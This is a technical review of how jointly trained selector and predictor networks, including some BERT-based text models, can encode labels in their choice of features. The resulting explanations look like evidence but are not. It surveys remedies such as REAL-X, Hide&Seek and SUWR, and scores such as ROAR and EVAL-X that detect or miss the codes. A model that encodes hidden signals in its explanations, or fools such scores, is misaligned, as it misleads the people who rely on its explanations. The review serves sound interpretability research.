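For the X-ray experiment, Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 images from a public collection. About half showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the rest were normal. Doctors can diagnose the condition by comparing the widths of the heart and chest, so a useful explanation should show the edges of both. The selectors chose blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers trained on 5,000 images and tested on 300.

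A model that received the whole image was 78.0% accurate, and each of the four methods scored within four points of that with its own predictor. With the evaluator, REAL-X fell to 70.3% and the three jointly trained methods fell to between 51.7% and 54.0%. On 300 images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost six points either way, so none of the jointly trained methods was measurably better than guessing, and the differences among them are too small to rank them.

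The evaluator's bias towards REAL-X could affect this result too, so the other half of the experiment is valuable. Two expert radiologists looked at the selections for 50 randomly chosen test images, with the methods in random order. For each image, they judged which selections gave enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly and ranked the four methods, with ties allowed. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08, so it came first or tied for first on almost every image. BASE-X averaged 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

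The study was small, with two raters and one condition, and cardiomegaly is a favourable case because the evidence is an outline that anyone trained can recognise. But the radiologists' judgements did not depend on a neural network's ability to handle masked images, and they matched the evaluator's results on which method showed real evidence. A reader can notice when a selection encodes the label instead of showing the evidence, as happened here.

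### Degeneration in text

Researchers who train selectors on text rather than images call this failure degeneration, a term that *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* used in 2019. The paper's example of a selector that signals the label with full stops and commas was hypothetical. Its experiments used Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's 2016 method, which trains a selector and a predictor jointly and penalises rationales that are long or broken into many pieces.

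One experiment, designed to provoke the problem, used passages about appearance from beer reviews and labeled a passage positive if the reviewer's score exceeded 0.5. A penalty applied to any rationale with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. On reviews held back from training, a model that read the full passages got 82.3% right, and the jointly trained system got 76.4%.

The system tended to select colour words. One positive review praised a large tan head of foam and the thick lacing it left on the glass, but the system kept only the words for the beer's dark brown colour. The paper suggests that the selected colours may encode the review's sentiment. Most of these passages open with a colour, so the selector could divide the colour words into two groups and select from one group for positive reviews and from the other for negative ones.

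That is a reasonable reading of the examples, but it doesn't fully account for the drop in accuracy. The selector reads the whole passage, so if it had classified the reviews well and passed the result on reliably, the predictor would have scored close to 82.3%, just as L2X came close to the full model on digits. The score was six points lower, so the selector classified the reviews poorly, or the two networks had learned a convention that worked on the training reviews but failed on new ones. The paper favours the second explanation. No test in this experiment separated the colours' own association with good reviews from the information in the selector's choice.

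Another experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence, although the paper presents it mainly as a test of its remedy. The researchers trained an extra predictor on the words the selector had left out. This predictor should perform badly if the rationale contains the important evidence. They ran the test on a balanced set of passages about appearance, with rationales of about eight words. The selectors tested included one that receives a prediction made from the full text.

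| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full text | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 method, given a prediction | 87.0% | 85.8% |

When the selector had access to the prediction, its partner did as well with about eight selected words as with the full text. Yet removing those words did slightly less damage than removing random ones. If the selector encoded the prediction in its choice of words, that would explain both results, because the words would not have needed to be evidence for the prediction. Repetition in the reviews could explain why the remaining words were still informative, but not why the selected words seemed to matter no more than random ones.

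Results were similar on longer reviews, which cover taste and smell as well as appearance. Human annotators had marked the sentences about appearance. When the selectors kept 10% of the words, giving the selector a prediction raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% but lowered the share of selected words that fell inside the marked sentences from 86.1% to 68.4%.

The effect was weaker in a 19-class task, where the system had to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence. Accuracy on the text left over by the selector with a prediction was 56.6%, compared with 64.9% on the text left over after random selection, so the selector had taken at least some real evidence. The paper's hypothesis was that degeneration would be less visible with more classes, because a more detailed label gives the selector better guidance during training.

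### Correlations that the selector creates

Two networks trained together can develop a code that nobody gave them. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace this to a sampling bias. The predictor learns only from the pieces that the selector samples from the dataset, and a word unrelated to the label in the full reviews can be related to it in the sample.

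Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and each contains both a full stop and a comma. The presence of a full stop says nothing about the label. Early in training, the selector happens to keep the full stop in 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones, and the comma in the rest. The predictor then receives 500 full stops, of which 300 come from positive reviews. Writing $T$ for the full stop and $g$ for the selector,

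$$P(y=1\mid T)=0.5,\qquad P(y=1\mid T,\,g)=0.6 .$$

The predictor learns to lean towards "positive" when it receives a full stop. The selector can then lower the shared loss by keeping full stops in more of the positive reviews. As it does so, the 60% figure rises and the predictor becomes more confident, which reinforces the selector's behaviour. A small accidental imbalance is enough to start this feedback loop.

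The dependence on $g$ is encoding, and Liu and colleagues add an account of how it begins. They think earlier work overlooked the problem by treating the selected pieces as ordinary samples from the data. They also show a trained system whose entire rationale for a positive beer review was one full stop. They call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the code imagined in 2019 has occurred at least once in practice.

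The main experiment by Liu and colleagues used a dataset of beer aroma reviews that earlier researchers had cleaned of known misleading correlations. Liu and colleagues removed prediction accuracy from the selector's objective, leaving only the requirements to keep about 10% of the text and avoid scattered words. The selector therefore had no reason to look for sentiment, and they treat its snippets as random. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on full texts.

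To check whether the snippets contained enough sentiment to predict the label, Liu and colleagues gave the same snippets to the predictor trained on full texts, which got only about 58% right. They conclude that the snippets contained little sentiment and that the other predictor had learned to treat trivial patterns as signs of the label. However, the other predictor did much worse on validation reviews than in training. Experiments with reviews of appearance and taste led to the same conclusion.

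### Overfitting or encoding?

The failure on validation reviews helps show whether the 95% reflects a learned code or memorisation. A code is a convention that the selector applies to every input, so a predictor that has learned it should also do well on new inputs, as L2X's did with 96.0% accuracy on test images. A predictor that has memorised its training snippets has learned accidents of those reviews, so its accuracy falls on new ones.

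Liu and colleagues' result looks mostly like memorisation. Their training set had about 30,000 reviews averaging 144 words, so a typical snippet had around 14 words, enough to tell one review from another. Training also didn't reward the selector for making its choices depend on the label. They might have come to depend on it by accident, but then the association should have carried over at least partly to the validation set.

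The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the snippets contained, since the predictor was trained on full reviews, not fragments. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* had trained a classifier on random words from reviews of beer appearance and reported accuracies of 65.7% with 10% of the words and 72.3% with 20%. Those figures come from a different aspect of the reviews and a different network. They suggest that even random fragments carry some sentiment, although both accuracies are far below 95%.

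The experiment shows that a flexible predictor will fit snippets that contain little information, which is one half of the feedback loop. It is plausible that a predictor that has memorised chance patterns in these snippets would then reward the selector for choosing them again, and that a code could develop as a result. The experiment could not test this second half because the selector received no feedback from the predictor.

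A second test comes closer because it uses the ordinary system, in which the selector and predictor do cooperate. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alongside that system. The attacker is another selector, which picks words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can flip the prediction for a negative review by selecting a full stop, whereas it would have to find praise in the review if the predictor relied on real praise.

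The attacker succeeded at a rate the paper calls "remarkably high" on all three sets of beer reviews. After Liu and colleagues trained the predictor to ignore the attacker's choices, the rate fell to around 50%. The high rate shows that the ordinary predictor reacted strongly to words that do not determine the label, but those words were not necessarily trivial. A reviewer who disliked a beer's appearance may have praised its taste, and an attacker can use that praise. Liu and colleagues discuss such mixed reviews and consider it a benefit if the predictor learns to ignore comments on the wrong aspect.

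The remedy trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's snippets, so the training itself should push the attacker's success rate to about 50%. The observed 50% confirms that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that encoding has stopped.

High accuracy did not guarantee good rationales. Liu and colleagues report that, on reviews of hotel service, the standard system reached 97.5% accuracy with 11% of the words, but only 34.2% of those words were in passages that human annotators had marked. Words outside those passages can still be real evidence, so this overlap is a looser measure than an evaluator's score. Liu and colleagues nevertheless stopped using accuracy as their main measure and compared systems by their overlap with the human annotations.

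### Conditions under which leakage appeared

Joint training is the condition with the best experimental support. BASE-X and REAL-X differ in which masks the predictor trains on, and BASE-X did worse on the digits, the X-rays and all three artificial datasets. The problem arises when the predictor learns from the selector's own masks, not simply because both networks are updated at the same time. When Jethani and colleagues finished training the REAL-X predictor before starting on the selector, the evaluator's AUROC changed by no more than 0.004.

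The 2019 beer experiments also varied whether the selector received a prediction of the label. Supplying one made the rationales less relevant but raised accuracy. This suggests that a selector encodes the label in its mask more readily when it doesn't have to work out the label first.

The evidence on sparsity is less direct. Jethani and colleagues tried several limits and penalties but reported only the setting they chose for each method, so their results do not show whether leakage grows as the limit tightens. On the image data, their rule for choosing the setting also favors codes, because it picks the fewest features that keep accuracy high, and a code needs fewer features than real evidence does. The argument that tight sparsity promotes leakage therefore rests mainly on their proofs. The L2X results offer some support, since L2X kept the control-flow feature most often when its limit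 allowed more features than it needed.

None of these experiments varied the value that replaces a hidden feature. In theory, a recognisable value makes leakage easier because it lets the predictor recover the mask. But L2X sets hidden features to zero, which is also the usual background value in these digit images. The one-pixel code still worked, presumably because the position of one bright pixel is visible even when everything around it is zero. Making the replacement value look ordinary may therefore not hide the mask as well as one would hope.

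A flexible predictor is probably also a condition for leakage, though no experiment changed only the predictor's capacity. In the closest comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced small recurrent networks with BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, in a variant of the standard system where the selector and predictor share an encoder. With about 10% of the words selected, overlap with the human annotations (on a scale from 0 to 100) fell from 50.8 to 26.4 for appearance, from 64.2 to 34.8 for aroma and from 60.2 to 30.9 for taste. However, the swap also changed the selector, and BERT may just be harder to train for this task.

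The problem also affects graph data, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that classify graphs and produce their own explanations. They show that many of these networks can reach the lowest possible error while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label.

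## Training a selector so that it leaks less

A jointly trained selector and predictor can use a code only if the selector's choice depends on features it then hides and the predictor learns what each choice means. Most remedies keep the predictor from learning the code or from detecting which features are missing. A few restrict the selector's input or penalise it for leaving evidence in the features it hides.

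### Training the predictor on random masks

In REAL-X, the selector still maximises the joint objective, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each feature kept. The predictor $f_\theta$ has an objective of its own, which contains no masks from the selector:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid m(x,r))\big].$$

Here $r$ is a random mask that keeps each feature with probability one half. Each step of the algorithm by Jethani and colleagues runs as follows:

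1. Draw a batch of labeled examples.
2. For each example, toss a fair coin for every feature to get a random mask, and sample a second mask from the selector.
3. Update the predictor so that it gives the true label a higher probability when it receives the randomly masked input.
4. Score the selector's mask by the predictor's log-probability for the true label, minus $\lambda$ for each feature kept, and update the selector towards masks that score well.

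REAL-X trains through the keep-or-hide choices in the last step using REBAR, a gradient estimator that samples real masks and uses a smooth approximation of them to reduce noise.

With enough data and capacity, the predictor's output approaches $P(y\mid x_s)$, the probability of the label given the kept values alone, so the selector cannot use the choice of mask as an arbitrary code for the label.

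The drawback is that the predictor has to handle every subset of features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Jethani and colleagues attribute the extra irrelevant features that REAL-X selects to this requirement. The share of irrelevant selections depends heavily on the set-up. On artificial data generated by the same rule, Jethani and colleagues found that 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) reported 15%, and Oosterhuis and colleagues reported 41.9%.

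Training on random masks that keep half the features also prepares a predictor poorly for very sparse masks. REAL-X predicted best when it kept the most features, and its predictions deteriorated quickly when Ellinson and colleagues raised the penalty on features. A partial fix is to draw random masks of the size that the selector will use. Puli and colleagues did this when they trained an evaluator on subsets sampled from those an explanation method could choose. Such masks are still independent of the input.

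### Replacing hidden values with random draws

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but try to conceal the mask from the predictor. Their method, Hide&Seek, has a selector network called Hide and a predictor network called Seek. Hide gives each feature a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and Seek receives

$$z_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat{x}_j,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen training example. A weight of 1 passes on the real value and a weight of 0 only the random one. Every feature always has some value, so there is no blank to notice. The formula is smooth, which means that ordinary gradients can train both networks at once. The penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows with the square of training time, so accuracy dominates early and sparsity late.

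After training, a feature counts as selected if its weight exceeds 0.5. A feature with a weight of 0.4 therefore counts as hidden, even though 40% of its real value still reaches the predictor.

The paper analyses leakage through "switch features", which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. In one example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. Temperature matters every day, so a correct explanation always includes it. But a selector trained jointly with the predictor can shorten the explanation by dropping temperature on every warm day, and the predictions stay just as good if the predictor learns that a missing temperature means "warm".

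This extends an earlier argument by Jethani and colleagues about decision trees, which required each branch to end in a different set of features. Even when both branches use the same features, a selector can reveal which branch was taken by keeping the switch feature in one and dropping it in the other.

The selector can do this for whichever range is most common. If the ranges are $A_1,\dots,A_N$, there is a leaking solution that scores better than the intended one and omits the switch feature $X$ with probability

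$$\max_k P(X\in A_k).$$

If the switch is the sign of a feature that is positive and negative equally often, the rate is 50%. This is a lower bound on how often leakage *can* hide the feature. Training may never find such a solution, and other codes may hide the feature more often. For example, if the branches use different features, the selector can drop the switch every time.

On three artificial datasets with a switch feature, INVASE kept the switch for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. Ellinson and colleagues take the closeness to 50% as support for their theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because INVASE's figure ranged from 6% to 84% in single runs with correlated features. More convincing evidence comes from restoring the switch to INVASE's selections by hand. This raised the share of relevant features found from between 83% and 90% to at least 99.8%, so almost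 everything INVASE had missed was the switch.

Hide&Seek and REAL-X both kept the switch feature for a median of 100% of inputs on all three datasets. Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, compared with 88% to 98% for REAL-X. Irrelevant features made up 3% to 4% of Hide&Seek's selections and 4% to 15% of REAL-X's. A typical Hide&Seek run took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

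The selectors made more mistakes on harder data. Ellinson and colleagues applied the same labeling rules to records of credit-card customers, in which bills from successive months are strongly correlated. Hide&Seek still found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of its selections were now irrelevant. REAL-X found only 48% to 79% of the relevant features, and a similar share of its selections were irrelevant. When they added 89 noise features to the artificial data, Hide&Seek scored 66, 77 and 70 out of 100 on a measure that combines both kinds of error. REAL-X scored 68 on all three datasets, and INVASE reached 84 on one of them.

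### How much the random draws guarantee

Random draws conceal the mask only if the predictor cannot distinguish replaced values from real ones, so the replacements have to come from the distribution of the hidden values given the kept ones, $p(x_{\text{hidden}}\mid x_{\text{kept}})$. If the explanation keeps a temperature of 40 °C and hides the heart rate, the replacement heart rate should come from patients with a similar fever.

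This conditional distribution is difficult to model, so Hide&Seek draws each replacement from the feature's own distribution across all patients. It may therefore combine a temperature of 40 °C with a heart rate of 55. A predictor that has learned how fever and heart rate usually go together could infer that one of the two is a replacement, and so recover part of the mask. If the features are independent, the conditional distribution is the same as the feature's own distribution, and the predictor can't recover the mask this way.

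An odd combination of values is much harder for the predictor to exploit than a blank, because it first has to learn how all the features vary together. In tests where every pair of features had a correlation of up to 0.9, Hide&Seek still kept the switch feature for at least 99.4% of inputs. Ellinson and colleagues also tried knockoffs, which are synthetic replacement values that preserve correlations. These didn't improve the results, and on one dataset the share of relevant features found fell from 98% to 89%.

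Even perfect conditional draws would leave a gap. The argument for them treats the set of kept features as fixed, whereas a selector chooses that set by reading the input. Suppose a label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, other features determine it, and one further feature is an unrelated fair coin. The selector keeps the coin when it happens to match the label, and otherwise lets a fresh toss replace it. The coin that reaches the predictor then matches the label with probability

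$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.75 .$$

The predictor cannot distinguish the fresh tosses from the others, but it does not need to. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with knockoffs, whose guarantee fails when the choice of features depends on the data. Their claim that leakage is "theoretically impossible" under conditional draws is therefore too strong. The coin trick is inefficient when one real feature would determine the label, which may be why they saw nothing like it in their tests.

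### Choosing features without seeing the rest

REAL-X and Hide&Seek both let the selector read the whole input. Oosterhuis and colleagues remove that access. They prove that a selection reveals nothing extra about the label or the hidden features if and only if its probability depends solely on the values of the features it shows.

An ordinary network that scores every possible mask and then normalises the scores would break this rule, because the normalisation depends on hidden features too. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), obeys the rule by building the mask up from nothing:

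1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Use only the features revealed so far to compute a probability of stopping. If the process stops, predict the label from what is visible.
3. Otherwise, use those same features to choose one or more new ones, reveal them and return to step 2, for at most $T$ rounds.

Once a feature is revealed, it stays revealed. The process is like a doctor ordering tests one at a time and reporting every result, so the report contains everything that influenced the choice of tests.

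This procedure provides the guarantee however the networks learn, so the selector and predictor can safely train together. Oosterhuis and colleagues use reinforcement learning. They sample a full sequence of $T$ selections, compute the loss after each one, and weight each loss by the probability that the process would have stopped there.

The drawback is that SUWR must choose the first feature before seeing any of the input, so the probability of picking each feature must be the same for every input. In the tests with a control-flow feature, SUWR consistently learned to reveal that feature first, which makes sense because its value indicates which features to select next. SUWR found 97% to 100% of the relevant features on these datasets and always included the control-flow feature. Its AUROC was between 0.810 and 0.896, within about 0.01 of a predictor given exactly the right features. REAL-X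 had an AUROC between 0.748 and 0.842.

On the first of these datasets, 20% of the features SUWR selected were irrelevant, compared with only 10.2% for INVASE, but INVASE often left out the control-flow feature. SUWR may be unable to avoid selecting some irrelevant features, because a feature has to stay in the explanation even if it turns out to be uninformative.

SUWR also runs the selector once per round, which is slow for inputs with many features. For small images of clothes, Oosterhuis and colleagues revealed pixels in patches of nine. Six patches chosen by SUWR gave better predictions than ten from a leading method that uses the same patches for every image. On handwritten digits, SUWR's advantage over a fixed set became marginal beyond thirty pixels.

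SUWR also excludes some leak-free selectors. Suppose exactly one of three features equals 1 and the others equal 0. Showing only the feature that equals 1 leaks nothing, because its value already implies the other two. SUWR cannot do this reliably, because it might reveal a 0 first and could not hide it again. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector when all combinations of feature values are possible, but they have not proved it.

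### Adding an adversary

Another approach is to leave the selector's access alone and penalise it when the evidence ends up outside the explanation. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* does this by turning its extra predictor, which trains on the leftover words, into an adversary called the complement predictor. If $L_p$ is the loss from the selected words and $L_c$ the loss from the leftover words, the selector pays a penalty of

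$$\max(L_p-L_c+h,\;0).$$

To avoid the penalty, the selector must ensure that the leftover words predict the label worse than the selected words do, by at least the margin $h$. This penalizes a selector that signals a positive review by selecting a full stop and leaves the praise unselected. The leftover text also has gaps where the selected words were, so the complement predictor can learn a positional code as easily as the main predictor can.

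The paper gives an example from a scathing review of a cloudy beer. A selector that had a prediction of the label but no adversary kept a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no". With the adversary, the selector kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The second selection is clearly better, though this is only one example.

This adversary fails to detect marginal encoding. In the three-coin example, the selector shows $a$ when $c=1$ and leaves out $b$ and $c$. Puli and colleagues prove that the leftover coins then carry no information about the label, so a complement predictor can only guess. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proves that its objective is optimal when a rationale predicts as well as the full text, is short, and leaves behind clearly less information than it contains. The encoding selector in the coin example meets all three conditions. The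 complement predictor can detect evidence left outside the explanation, but not a missing feature that matters only in combination with the ones shown.

Liu and colleagues direct their adversary, the attacker, at the predictor instead. They train the predictor to ignore the attacker's choices, so a full stop no longer works as a sign of a good review if the attacker has found that code. Any codes the attacker misses remain. The method needs a second selector and can make the predictor less certain about real evidence that the attacker has used.

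### Why studies disagree about REAL-X

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that it leaks, and Puli and colleagues found that it produced encoding explanations. The example of the three coins helps explain how these findings can all be true. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the label for four explanations, where values closer to zero are better.

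| Explanation | Predictor trained on random masks | Jointly trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| $a$ when $c=1$, $b$ when $c=0$ | −0.44 | −0.33 |
| The same coin, plus $c$ | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Under joint training, adding $c$ does not improve the score, so the selector drops it however small the penalty per feature. With REAL-X, adding $c$ improves the score by about 0.12, so the selector keeps $c$ if the penalty per feature is lower than that. If the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.25, the selector shows the relevant coin without $c$, and above that it shows nothing. If the selector is limited to a single feature, it cannot add $c$ to the coin, and its best option is to show the relevant coin alone. That explanation encodes, even though the predictor has not learned a code.

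Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X under such a limit, allowing it to show only one input. In their simulations, one of five inputs decided which of two others determined the label. REAL-X's choice matched the marginal encoding in at least 80% of cases. Some mismatch is expected, because when the two relevant inputs have the same value, showing either gives the same score.

Puli and colleagues also built images from four patches, in which a colour decided whether the upper or lower animal picture set the label. REAL-X, which could show only one patch, matched the marginal encoding on the whole dataset, showing the relevant animal and never the colour. STRIPE-X, a score designed to penalise encoding, detected the encoding in both tests. Poor training is unlikely to explain why REAL-X encoded, because they searched directly for the best-scoring subset in the simulations and computed the objective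 exactly over all four choices for the images.

The favourable results come from experiments with looser limits on the number of selected features. On the artificial data, Jethani and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest accuracy, and REAL-X could select the control-flow feature along with the others. Ellinson and colleagues also set no fixed limit on the number of features. They define leakage as the predictor using the pattern of hidden features, and REAL-X prevents that.

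Oosterhuis and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a selection leaks if it reveals anything about a hidden feature, even one unrelated to the label. They tested REAL-X on ten binary features arranged in five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features equalled 1. The problem was small enough for them to compute the best trade-off between accuracy and sparsity that any leak-free selector could achieve. REAL-X, with its loss changed to squared error to suit numerical labels, did better than that limit, so its selections must have depended on the values of features it hid.

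This does not show that its predictor decoded the masks, because access to hidden values is enough to beat the leak-free limit. In the coin example, a selector that reads $c$ and then hides it scores −0.44 with a predictor that knows no code, while the best blind choice of one coin scores −0.61.

Better training would not have fixed REAL-X's failure in the one-patch test. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that when a selector may reveal only one feature and every combination of feature values is possible, it can avoid leakage only by choosing that feature without looking at the input. No leak-free method could have picked the relevant animal for each image. A selector allowed two patches could reveal the colour first and then the relevant animal. Letting a selector reveal more features may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

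The table below compares the options.

| Method | Route closed | Remaining weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Codes that a predictor would learn from the selector's masks | Omits control-flow features when the limit is tight or the price per feature is high | The predictor must handle all subsets and does poorly on very sparse ones; more irrelevant features |
| Hide&Seek | Reading the mask from blanks | Correlations can expose replaced values, and the choice can still depend on hidden features | Little computing time, but partly hidden values still reach the predictor |
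| SUWR | Any influence of hidden features on the selection | The first choice is blind, and uninformative features stay in the explanation | One run of the selector per round |
| Complement predictor | Leaving the evidence outside the explanation | Marginal encoding | A third network and a margin to tune |
| Attacker on the predictor | Trivial words that the predictor treats as signs of the label | Codes that the attacker does not find | A second selector, and possibly less confidence in real evidence |

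## Which scores detect encoding and which miss it

Most scores for explanations measure how well a model predicts the label from the selected features, so an encoding selector can do well on them. Puli and colleagues define two standards for a score. A score *weakly detects* encoding if no encoding explanation achieves the best possible score, and *strongly detects* it if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

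Weak detection is enough when it is possible to search all explanations and take the one with the highest score. But a limit on the number of features often puts the best possible score out of reach, and a weak detector may then rank the remaining explanations in the wrong order. Strong detection also covers those cases, but it is a strict standard. An explanation that always shows the same useless feature does not encode, so it has to outscore an encoding explanation that shows real evidence. That ranking suits a test for encoding, but not a general measure of how helpful an explanation is.

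### The original model on masked inputs

The check that needs the least compute is to run the model being explained on the masked inputs, without further training, and measure its accuracy. Like Dabkowski and Gal's frozen classifier, this model cannot learn the selector's code, but masked inputs differ from the inputs it was trained on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of intact photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, but a new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the photographs, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had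 not been trained on such images.

Scoring an explanation by removing features without retraining the model can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, as if those features had mattered. A retrained model's accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

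### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), around this observation:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% with the average colour, then repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. At each level, train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images. Average over five runs.

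A large fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. By this measure, three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

Later papers do not always describe ROAR this way. Jethani and colleagues present it as retraining on the features that the explanation keeps. Hooker and colleagues call that variant KAR ("keep and retrain") and report it only in a supplement, where it barely distinguished between methods. If the mask contains a code, a retrained classifier can use it to predict accurately in either test. That accuracy raises the explanation's score in KAR but lowers it in ROAR, where the classifier reads the code from the pattern of removed features.

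*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already remarked that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained model extra cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how these cues enter the score. If $z$ is the image after filling the holes, $s$ the mask and $y$ the label, then

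$$I(z;y)=I(z;y\mid s)+I(s;y)-I(s;y\mid z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, $I(z;y\mid s)$ is the information in the remaining pixel values and $I(s;y)$ is the information in the mask. The last term is what the mask would add for someone who already had the filled image. If the holes are obvious, it adds nothing, and the mask's information counts in full.

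Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks alone, without any pixel values, to see how much the mask could contribute to accuracy. With masks from small photographs in ten categories, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. A retrained classifier can therefore score well while largely ignoring the pixel values. This does not mean that the masks encoded the label in Puli and colleagues' sense, because when a mask identifies a ship by tracing its outline, the pixels inside the outline might identify it too.

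ROAR can penalise a good explanation when the mask itself reveals the label. Rong and colleagues give the example of a task where the label is the side of the image on which an object appears. A good explanation marks the object, but removing it leaves a hole on the same side, so the retrained classifier still predicts the label correctly and the explanation gets a poor score.

A variant called ROAD ("remove and debias") fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the holes much harder to find. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods with the usual constant fill (a rank correlation of −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with ROAD's fill. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips it and saves about 99% of the computing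 time.

A better way of filling masked inputs does not solve the problem of marginal encoding, because the problem does not depend on a model detecting which inputs were masked. In the three-coin example, the encoding selector shows whichever of $a$ and $b$ determines the label, but never $c$, the coin that decides between them. ROAR's retrained model, like the complement predictor, can only guess from the leftover coins, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible ROAR score. Puli and colleagues conclude that ROAR does not even weakly detect encoding.

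ROAR has another fault that is unrelated to codes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred importance maps from various methods, without using the model or the images. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. This is probably because blurred maps mark solid patches, and removing a patch destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside their scores.

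### Training a classifier on the selected text

Jain and colleagues designed FRESH to build text classifiers, and other researchers later used it as a score. The original measure is how well the final classifier performs on the extracted snippets. Puli and colleagues instead describe a test of how well a model predicts from the text that remains after the snippet is deleted.

The encoding explanation in the coin example gets the top score under both versions. In the version Puli and colleagues describe, the remaining coins reveal nothing about the label. In the original version, the classifier receives only a 0 or 1, without knowing which coin it came from. It can learn to repeat this value and be right 90% of the time, as often as with all three coins. Deleting the blanks therefore hides the mask but does not remove the effect of the selector's choice.

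Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why the extractor chose a particular snippet. They also ran a check in which people replaced the final classifier. This check is harder to fool with an arbitrary code, because people who have not trained on a selector's output cannot know that a full stop means "positive". The table shows how often the human readers chose the right label for 100 items per task, using continuous passages of about the same length.

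| Source of the passage | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH | 92% | 69% |
| Random | 84% | 65% |

The FRESH passages from film reviews probably contained more evidence than random ones. On reading comprehension, the four-point difference is too small to mean much with 100 items. But the FRESH classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.67 on those snippets, almost as high as the 0.68 of a classifier given the full passages. Its score was therefore a poor guide to how much a person could learn from the snippets. Human readers would still miss marginal encoding, because anyone shown the relevant coin would guess the value on it and usually be right.

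### Why EVAL-X is only a weak detector

EVAL-X is the name Jethani and colleagues gave to their evaluator trained on random masks, which exposed L2X's one-pixel code. Puli and colleagues study the version that scores an explanation method $e$ by the average log-probability of the true label:

$$\text{EVAL-X}(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x_v)\big],$$

where $v$ is the subset that $e$ selects for the input $x$.

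EVAL-X is a weak detector because an explanation that gets the best possible score cannot be encoding. The score is an average log-probability, which is highest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. To get the best score, an explanation's displayed values must therefore give the same prediction as the whole input, so the selector's choice adds nothing to the prediction.

In the coin example, when the encoding selector shows $a=1$, the evaluator gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, although the label is 1 in 90% of such cases. This is where the selector's score of −0.44 comes from:

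$$0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3\approx-0.44 .$$

Scores are in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation below the maximum of −0.33 but above always showing $c$, which scores −0.69 and does not encode. EVAL-X therefore fails the strong standard.

Under a limit of one coin, the best available score is −0.44. Optimising EVAL-X under that limit therefore produces the encoding explanation, however accurate the evaluator is, as happened with REAL-X.

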